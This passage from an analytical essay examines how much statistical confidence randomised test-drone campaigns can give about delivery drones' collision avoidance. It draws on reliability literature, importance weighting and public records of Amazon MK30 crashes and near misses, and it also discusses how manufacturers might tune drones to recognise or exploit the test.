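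Nuclear engineers already use this calculation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the computer that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency went through 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The paper also lists conditions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, attaches to such claims, including that the tests are independent, that they occur in the same proportions as in real use, and that the testers can detect any failure. A reactor protection system fits these conditions well, and better than a delivery drone does, because the system should shut the reactor down in every simulated incident and resets afterwards.

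### How this compares with aircraft safety

The most often quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The upper limit on the failure rate from 3,000 clean ten-minute runs is 0.6% per hour, six million times the airliner requirement.

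The comparison is harsh, since a delivery drone carries nobody and many of its failures would only delay a parcel. The limit is also weak by more modest standards. If 100 drones each made ten flights a day like those in the test, an average of one failure a day across the fleet would still be consistent with the 3,000 clean runs.

More testing doesn't close a gap of this size. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers with one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. For one program, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding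 the last one would take 340,000 years.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees 500 hours without a failure, should give only even odds that the next 500 hours will also be free of failures. A fleet of 100 drones would accumulate those next 500 flight hours in five hours.

Cheaper computing has since made very large simulated campaigns possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this relaxes the limit on the number of tests. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the check that decides whether a run passed. They also complain that others credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people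 can collect about it.

### What earlier evidence can add

An agency usually has some evidence about a drone before testing it, which may include simulation results, records from similar drones and an account of how the manufacturer developed the software. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the test results, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a more cautious version called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

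Suppose that before the campaign the agency is 80% confident that the delivery drone fails at most one run in 10,000. It wants to be 95% confident that the drone fails at most one in 1,000. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of its belief sits just above one in 1,000, where a perfect record does least to rule it out. After *n* clean runs, its confidence is at least:

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

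This reaches 95% after about 1,730 runs, compared with about 3,000 for the standard limit. If the agency had been only 50% confident at the start, it would have needed about 3,270. Prior evidence therefore has to be fairly strong before it saves any flying, and the agency has to defend the 80% as well as the runs. (The two kinds of 95% also differ, since the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this particular drone.)

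Passed tests count for less when the drone will fly in different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and is about to drive in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 summer ones in the paper's example, and further winter driving adds less and less. An agency could use this reasoning when a drone moves from a busy test site to a quieter one. It could hardly use it for a manufacturer's solo flights, because flying in traffic is presumably harder than flying alone.

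*Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) applies the conservative approach to vehicles already in service. Operators start with a few trips, and safe operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction for the next. That would let an agency approve a drone on less evidence, but the public would bear some of the risk of the early flights.

### The test's encounters are not those of service

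These limits all concern the mix of encounters that the test drone produces. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for self-driving cars. Testers choose difficult scenarios, and even if they cover every one on their list, they don't know how often the car would crash on the road. To find out, they need the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation.

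If each run contains one kind of encounter, the failure rate in service is the average of the drone's failure rates in each kind, weighted by how common that kind is in service. Bishop and Povyakalo use this to adjust the upper limit that a perfect test record puts on the failure rate. The new limit is approximately the old one multiplied by the largest ratio of a kind's share in service to its share in the tests. If the agency flies 75 runs of each of four kinds of encounter, head-on encounters make up 25% of the tests. If they make up 70% of encounters in service, their ratio is 70/25 = 2.8, and the limit from 300 runs without a failure rises from 1% to 2.8%.

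The limit can rise far more if a rarely tested kind of encounter turns out to be more common in real use than expected. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 passed tests give a limit of 0.1%, but only six of them cover one class of event. If that class made up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the limit would rise to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that class beforehand would have kept it to about 0.22%. This is another reason to give every kind of encounter a minimum share of the test campaign, even the kinds the agency expects to be rare.

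### Weighting each run

When some runs fail, the agency can estimate the service failure rate by giving each run a weight. The probability of a whole run is a product with one factor for every event in it: the test drone's moves, the delivery drone's moves, and chance events such as gusts. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write it in this form. Now imagine an ordinary aircraft in service making the same moves as the test drone. The weight compares the probability of the run in service with its probability in the test:

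Weight = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / σ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the other aircraft's move at step *t*, hₜ is everything that happened in the run before that move, σ is the test drone's policy and π is a policy that describes service traffic. Π means the product of the ratios over all steps. The probabilities of the delivery drone's own moves are unknown, but they are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel and don't appear in the formula.

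They cancel only if the weather is comparable in both settings and the delivery drone responds the same way to the same situation. A drone that could recognise the test drone, perhaps from its radio identifier, might respond differently.

The estimated service rate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs. Suppose the delivery drone fails five of 1,000 runs, and all five involve another aircraft arriving at a house just as it leaves. This kind of encounter makes up 10% of the test runs but only 1% of service flights. If the moves within it are otherwise alike in both, each failed run has a weight of 1/10:

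5 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.05%

Counting gives the same answer. The drone failed five of about 100 such encounters, or 5%. Taking 5% of 1% gives 0.05%. The raw failure rate of 0.5% would have been ten times too high.

An agency shouldn't put too much trust in the 0.05% estimate, though. The other 900 runs had no failures, which only limits the failure rate in those encounters to 0.33%. Those encounters make up 99% of service, so they account for most of the remaining doubt, and the true failure rate in service could be more than six times the estimate.

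The agency also needs to know π. If it has to rely on expert judgement to estimate π, the estimated failure rate is no more reliable than that judgement.

### Why long runs give unreliable estimates

In the example, every failed run had the same weight. If the agency computes weights move by move, they can vary enormously, because the ratios multiply. Suppose the test drone chooses between two moves with equal probability at every step, while service traffic chooses the first 80% of the time. Each first move multiplies the weight by 1.6 and each second move multiplies it by 0.4:

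| Moves by the test drone | Weight if it makes each move equally often | Largest possible weight | What 1,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 17 | 158 runs |
| 12 | 0.07 | 281 | 25 runs |
| 18 | 0.02 | 4,722 | 4 runs |

The last column uses a common rule of thumb, which divides the number of runs by the average squared weight. With 18 moves, as in the longest runs of the 2021 experiments, almost all the runs have weights near zero, and a few rare ones largely determine the estimate. If the delivery drone failed in a run with the largest weight, the estimated failure rate from 1,000 runs would be 472%, which is impossible.

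A campaign can therefore be too varied for this purpose, because fewer runs resemble service as the test drone's behaviour differs more from that of service traffic. The agency can avoid most of this problem by weighting each run only by its kind of encounter, as in the example with five failures. It must then assume that the details within each kind matter little or vary in the test as they would in service. I think this weighting is usually the better choice, provided the agency defines the kinds of encounter before it sees the results.

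### Traffic that doesn't give way

Some service traffic can't be given a weight. The method in the 2021 paper deletes every move that could lead to a collision, so the test drone makes those moves with probability zero, but other aircraft may make them. For example, a pilot who hasn't seen the delivery drone may fly straight at it. No run in the campaign can represent that flight, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

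Suppose 5% of service flights involve an aircraft that makes one of these moves. The weighted estimate counts all of those flights as passes, so it masks any failures in them. The delivery drone might fail every one, so even a million test runs without a failure could not bring the upper limit on its service failure rate below 5%.

The agency can at least find out how much service traffic the test drone can't reproduce by averaging the weights of all runs, passed or failed. The average should approach 1 if the test drone can make every move that service traffic makes, and 0.95 if 5% of service flights include moves it can't make. With long runs, the average may vary too much to show such a small difference.

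If the ban on collisions were a soft constraint, the dangerous moves would have a small probability, but the weights would be very large and some of the crashes would be real. The agency needs separate evidence about aircraft that hold their course, either from virtual aircraft or from flights on safely offset paths. That evidence has its own limit, based on the number of encounters it includes.

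### When the runs are not independent

Suppose the delivery drone's camera can't detect other aircraft in a certain kind of haze, which occurs on one day in ten. The drone fails every run on those days, so its average failure rate is 10%. If the agency flies all 300 runs in one day, the drone has a 90% chance of passing them all, and the agency will conclude that the drone fails at most 1% of runs. If the agency flies ten runs on each of 30 days with unrelated weather, the chance of passing them all falls to 4%. But the agency then has only 30 independent observations of the weather, which support an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate rather than 1%.

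The test drone's random choices make its routes independent from run to run, but the runs still share the day's weather, the site and the aircraft, so their results can be correlated.

A single site may have unusually good satellite reception or few confusing objects in the background. A single airframe may have a better-calibrated sensor than the drones customers will buy. Faults can carry over from one run to the next, for example if an error corrupts the software's memory, so the agency should restart the software between runs. Clean runs with an old version of the software don't count towards a new version.

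Extra runs add no evidence if a success is always followed by another success. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model tests in which each result depends on the one before. In this extreme case, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses has almost a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

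The paper also considers an assessor who suspects, with 5% probability, that the tests are connected. The assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first as clean runs accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long perfect record is also what one would expect from tests that are too easy, or from a faulty check that passes everything.

An agency can look for these problems directly. It could switch off a delivery drone's avoidance system and put the drone through the part of the campaign that uses virtual aircraft. If that drone passes too, the clean runs are little evidence that the avoidance system works. The agency should also spread the real flights over several sites, seasons and airframes, even though this makes each run more expensive.

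### What a failed run establishes

A single failure proves that the delivery drone can fail, whatever the mixture of encounters and whether or not the runs were independent. If a manufacturer claims that its drone always gives way to traffic from the right, one clear counterexample refutes the claim, but no number of passes can prove it. A failed run also leaves a log that engineers can study to find the cause, once they have ruled out a fault in the test drone or an encounter that no drone could have escaped.

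A single failure gives only a rough estimate of how often the drone fails. If the drone fails one of 300 test runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure probability runs from 0.008% to 1.8%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end.

To support a limit of 0.1% with one failure allowed, the agency needs about 4,740 runs instead of 3,000, and it has to choose that rule before the campaign starts. Salako and Muhammad analyse software that can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If a cautious assessor can't rule out that a good system would almost never fail in one of these ways, a single failure of that kind reduces their worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only that something failed, the same assessor can regain confidence with more successful runs, but only because the log omits the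 type of failure. An agency should therefore record whether the delivery drone failed to avoid an aircraft or dodged unnecessarily.

Yet a failure can make the successful tests around it more convincing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) identifies cases where an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent is more confident after a few failures among many successes than after a perfect record. A mixed record rules out the possibility that every test was bound to have the same result.

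After a failure, the manufacturer will usually change the software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse the repair could make the system. In the tests of nuclear software that Bishop and Povyakalo describe, engineers correct the software after a failure and restart the tests from the beginning.

If the repairs don't work, a manufacturer that keeps starting again can still pass by chance. A drone that fails 1% of its runs has a 5% chance of completing a 300-run campaign without a failure, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Under a zero-failure rule like the FAA's, the regulator therefore needs to see every earlier attempt as well as the one that passed.

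## Which dangers would these tests miss?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit a crane, an apartment building and two household cables while serving customers. No report mentions another aircraft in any of these crashes, so testing with a test drone would probably have missed the faults that caused them. Encounters like those the four-house test is meant to cover have also happened, but the public knows much less about them.

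### What the drones hit

The MK30 flies under an exemption and an air carrier certificate rather than a type certificate, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2024). Its accidents therefore provide little evidence about the FAA's type-certification flights, but they show what goes wrong when delivery drones fly every day.

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 a.m. and saw no obstacles. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. At 9:49 the first drone, flying a planned route about 200 feet above the ground, hit the crane's boom. The second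 hit the crane at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports, while the crane operator was still assessing the first strike.

The NTSB has published the facts of the Tolleson crashes but no probable cause, so it is still unclear why the drones' own sensors didn't prevent them. Amazon said neither the drones nor their technology was at fault. It paused its Arizona deliveries for a day and added inspections for cranes, CNA reported.

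An Amazon MK30 drone hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026. A witness said it moved slowly towards the wall (AVweb, *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*), and Amazon said it was in vertical flight at the time (BGR, *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building*, 2026). Neither the FAA nor the NTSB appears to have published a cause.

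On 20 November 2026, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing after a delivery. It also hit a garage and became entangled in power lines, according to the FAA's preliminary report, quoted in Mint. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026). A year earlier, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing after a delivery. The FAA investigated that crash, but the NTSB did not because it fell below the board's threshold, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

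Three of these four MK30 accidents happened in vertical flight close to a home. The four-house world model leaves out that part of the flight, because the drone "visits" a house by entering its cell, and the descent, the package drop and the climb all take place inside that cell.

The accidents are rare compared with the number of flights. Amazon says it flies nearly 6,000 drones a day and has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026, according to CNN. If that means at least 200,000, the two publicly reported crashes of 2026 are at most one per 100,000 deliveries. The true rate may be higher, because the fullest public list of incidents, DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026), relies on news stories, videos and public records and could miss some crashes. The list includes no serious injuries.

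If a drone crashes once per 100,000 flights, 3,000 test runs would have only a 3% chance of including a crash, even if the test site reproduced every cable and crane that the drone meets in service.

### A test in which a second drone did expose a fault

Amazon has flown a test similar to the proposed one. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test of how the MK30 makes an emergency landing, held at Amazon's range in Pendleton, Oregon. The team put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, hit the cart, and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the MK30's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

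The MK30 avoided the other aircraft, which the four-house test would check, but crashed because of an obstacle below. Testers flying over an empty field might have recorded the descent as a success. The four-house model couldn't have produced this encounter because its grid is flat. An agency could fix both problems by adding height to the model and obstacles to the test site.

The case is also evidence for scripted tests, because Amazon's staff arranged the cart, the hover and the second drone in one flight. A randomised policy might have needed many runs to combine all three.

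A test drone could also help explain emergency landings in service. FLYING reports that the MK30 lands this way when it encounters unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic. In September 2026, MK30s landed beside a road in Baton Rouge and on a lawn in Waco, and DroneXL says Amazon has not explained why. Air traffic is only one possible cause, but a test campaign would show how often another aircraft causes the drone to abandon its delivery.

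### Near misses with other aircraft

The best public figure for near misses comes from Amazon, which said that its detect-and-avoid system had prevented two potential mid-air collisions in more than 70,000 drone flights. One was with a helicopter that was not broadcasting its position as the rules required. Amazon gave the figure during a lobbying dispute, in a letter described in Reuters' *Amazon unit withdraws from drone trade group, raises safety concerns* (2026). Its drone unit left the Commercial Drone Alliance in March 2026. The trade group opposed a proposed requirement for drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

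Two events in 70,000 flights is one in 35,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 9,700 to one in 290,000. If conditions were similar, a fleet making 6,000 flights a day would face such an encounter between once every two days and once every seven weeks. However, Amazon decided what counted as a potential collision, and it was arguing for equipment its drones already carry. The trade group, whose members include Wing and Zipline, would prefer low-flying aircraft to broadcast their position, and says its members have completed millions of safe operations.

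Both of Amazon's encounters were with crewed aircraft. No public report appears to describe a near miss between two companies' delivery drones in service. The FAA has authorised Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, where they share their planned routes. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports Flytrex's claim that it has had no conflicts with Wing in their shared airspace there. Because this is a company's claim about coordinated flights, it is mainly evidence that the planning works. It doesn't show how the drones would avoid each other if the planning failed.

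Some manufacturers may not intend their avoidance systems to avoid other drones. Amazon wrote to the FAA that detect and avoid protects against traditional aircraft, while traffic management keeps drones apart (reprinted in UAS Vision's *Amazon Comments on Proposed FAA Drone Regulations*). An agency should therefore ask what the manufacturer claims its system can avoid before failing a drone for not avoiding another drone. Two MK30s collided in September 2024 during a test of engine failures, but FLYING does not report whether either was supposed to avoid the other.

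Ryan's *CAA Warns of Emergency Flight Disruptions by Drones* reports that drones disrupted nine British air ambulance flights in 2025. That is roughly one mission in 5,400, and nothing suggests that delivery drones were responsible. One chief pilot pointed out that air ambulances have no sensors for detecting drones. A crew may therefore not know that a delivery drone is nearby, so a test drone that knows the delivery drone's exact position is a poor substitute for that crew.

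### Dangers outside the world model

The four-house model has two aircraft, but a delivery hub may have many more in the air. DroneXL reported that an Amazon manager said the Baton Rouge site could fly ten drones at once. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and avoiding one neighbour can bring a drone close to another. The contradictory instructions that Lee and colleagues found in simulation appeared only with three aircraft.

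Adding a third drone to the model would greatly increase the computation needed. If the third drone could fly anywhere on the 8 × 8 grid, it would multiply the earlier count of about 885,000 states by 64, to about 57 million, not counting any record of the houses it had visited. To test for crowded airspace, an agency would probably have to use simulation or fly one computed test drone among several scripted ones.

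Crewed aircraft differ from the test drone in speed as well as in how they respond. Two MK30s flying head-on at 73 mph would close 1.6 kilometres in 25 seconds. A helicopter at 120 knots and an MK30 would close about 2.4 kilometres in the same time, so the MK30's sensors would need about 50% more range to give the same warning. A helicopter is also much larger, so a camera may detect it sooner. Neither a pass nor a failure against a small, slow drone therefore shows whether the delivery drone would avoid a helicopter.

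Sensor and radio faults can affect both drones at once. Jamming of satellite navigation signals near the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico has caused a series of near misses between aircraft, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). The NTSB is investigating whether jamming contributed to a fatal crash there in May 2026. If jamming hit a test site where both drones relied on satellite positions, the test drone could no longer locate either aircraft, and its guarantee against collisions would no longer hold. Testing this fault with a virtual aircraft would be safer.

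The tests would also miss dangers from conditions that don't occur at the test site. FLYING reports that Amazon learned dust could disturb the MK30's altitude sensors after it began flying the drone in the Arizona desert. Even high-entropy test drone routes in Oregon would not have revealed this problem.

### When the software changes

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones at Pendleton cut power to their propellers at 217 and 183 feet, within four minutes of each other. Bloomberg's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that false readings from their lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, made the software treat the drones as having landed. According to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB blamed a recent software update for the wrong altitude.

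Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar easier to confuse in rain. FLYING says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, so although the update did play a role, the trigger is uncertain.

For the MK30, Amazon also removed the two metal prongs that the previous model, the MK27, used to detect contact with the ground. The MK27's software registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so one false lidar reading could not have overridden both prongs. Amazon disputes that the prongs would have prevented the crashes. It says that the new drone is safer and that it has since added other inputs so that a single bad lidar reading can't cause an accident.

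Amazon lost two drones, but it was still testing the upgrade when they crashed, so the retesting worked in this case. The company later paused its deliveries to change the software and needed the FAA's approval before it could resume, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March 2025.

Section 21.93 of the US aviation regulations classifies design changes to aircraft with a type certificate as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Any other change is major, and the manufacturer has to show that the altered aircraft still complies. The rule does not list which flights to repeat, so the manufacturer and the FAA have to work that out for each change.

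Someone has to judge the effect of a change before testing it, which is difficult. A seemingly minor adjustment to an altitude sensor could shut off the engines. The effect of retraining a camera system is even harder to judge, because retraining can change how the system responds to almost any image, including those it previously handled well.

Replaying old flights could save some of the retesting. Suppose the old software passed 300 runs and the agency kept the raw sensor data. It can feed that data to the new software and compare the commands. If the commands match throughout a run, the new version would have flown it the same way and passed, so the old pass counts for the new version too. The agency has to simulate or fly again only the runs where the commands differ.

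This works only if the manufacturer hasn't used the logs to train or adjust the new version. It also suits small fixes better than a retrained perception system, which will rarely produce identical commands. The agency could accept small differences, but it would have to show that they don't matter in a close encounter.

### Drones that recognise the test

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, described earlier, had to detect when the car was being tested. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, it used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers in a fixed speed pattern and nobody steers. The fraud began to come to light when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from cars on ordinary roads.

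If the test drone flew unpredictably, a manufacturer could not store its route and program the right response at each point. But the delivery drone could still detect the test from the site's coordinates, the test drone's radio identifier or appearance, or the unusual job of visiting the same four houses over and over.

A manufacturer could also exploit the rules of the test without detecting anything. If it knows the test drone always gives way, it can program its own drone to hold its course and deliver on time. Randomising the route doesn't hide this rule, so the agency would still need to count last-moment dodges and fly virtual aircraft to catch such a drone.

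Manufacturers can tune a drone to the test without meaning to cheat. Engineers who see their drone fail to detect the test drone will naturally add pictures of it to the training data, and the system may then learn to spot that one white quadcopter very well. To limit this, an agency could use several models of test drone, change their identifiers and fly at unannounced sites. It should also test a delivery drone taken from normal production.

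The nearest equivalent of the West Virginia road tests would be to compare the drone's behaviour in service with its behaviour in the test campaign, such as whether it starts to turn at the same distance from other aircraft. At Amazon's reported rate of one potential collision per 35,000 flights, collecting 30 serious encounters would take about a million flights. Milder encounters would be more common, but operators would have to record them.

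### How much other evidence can cover

A defender of the proposal can fairly reply that nobody expects one test to find every danger. Engineers already cause faults deliberately in tests, regulators limit where drones fly, and operators report what goes wrong. The MK30's record gives some idea of how well these measures work.

Fault tests are probably the strongest of the three. Amazon simulates system failures, obstructed landing zones and fog, according to FLYING. Its cart test exposed a serious weakness before any customer was nearby. But engineers can only inject the faults they think of. After the Waco crash, a thin cable above a delivery point was an obvious case to test. Amazon has not said whether it tested this. A year later, the same kind of accident happened in Michigan.

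Operating limits and ground procedures depend on the surroundings staying as the operator found them. Amazon's scans in Tolleson did not show a crane that went up about half an hour later. More frequent scans would reduce the time a new obstacle could go undetected, but would not eliminate it. Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic, told WXYZ that some low-altitude locations are not mapped well enough, and suggested adding more detection to the aircraft itself.

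Incident reporting can reveal dangers that nobody foresaw, but only if operators report enough. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report serious injuries and property damage above $500, not counting damage to the drone. A near miss with a helicopter or an emergency landing on a lawn causes neither. An operator's exemption may add other reporting duties, and Amazon itself reported the Waco crash. But the public learned of the two avoided mid-air collisions from a letter to a trade group.

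Regulators also need to know how many flights the reports cover. DroneXL's *Drone Delivery Tracker* (2026) gives totals of more than 70,000 flights for Amazon, a million deliveries for Wing and 2.5 million for Zipline, but it does not calculate incident rates because the totals cover different periods, countries and aircraft. To compare service with a test campaign, a regulator would need each operator's flight hours by model and software version, and a record of every loss of separation and every manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft.
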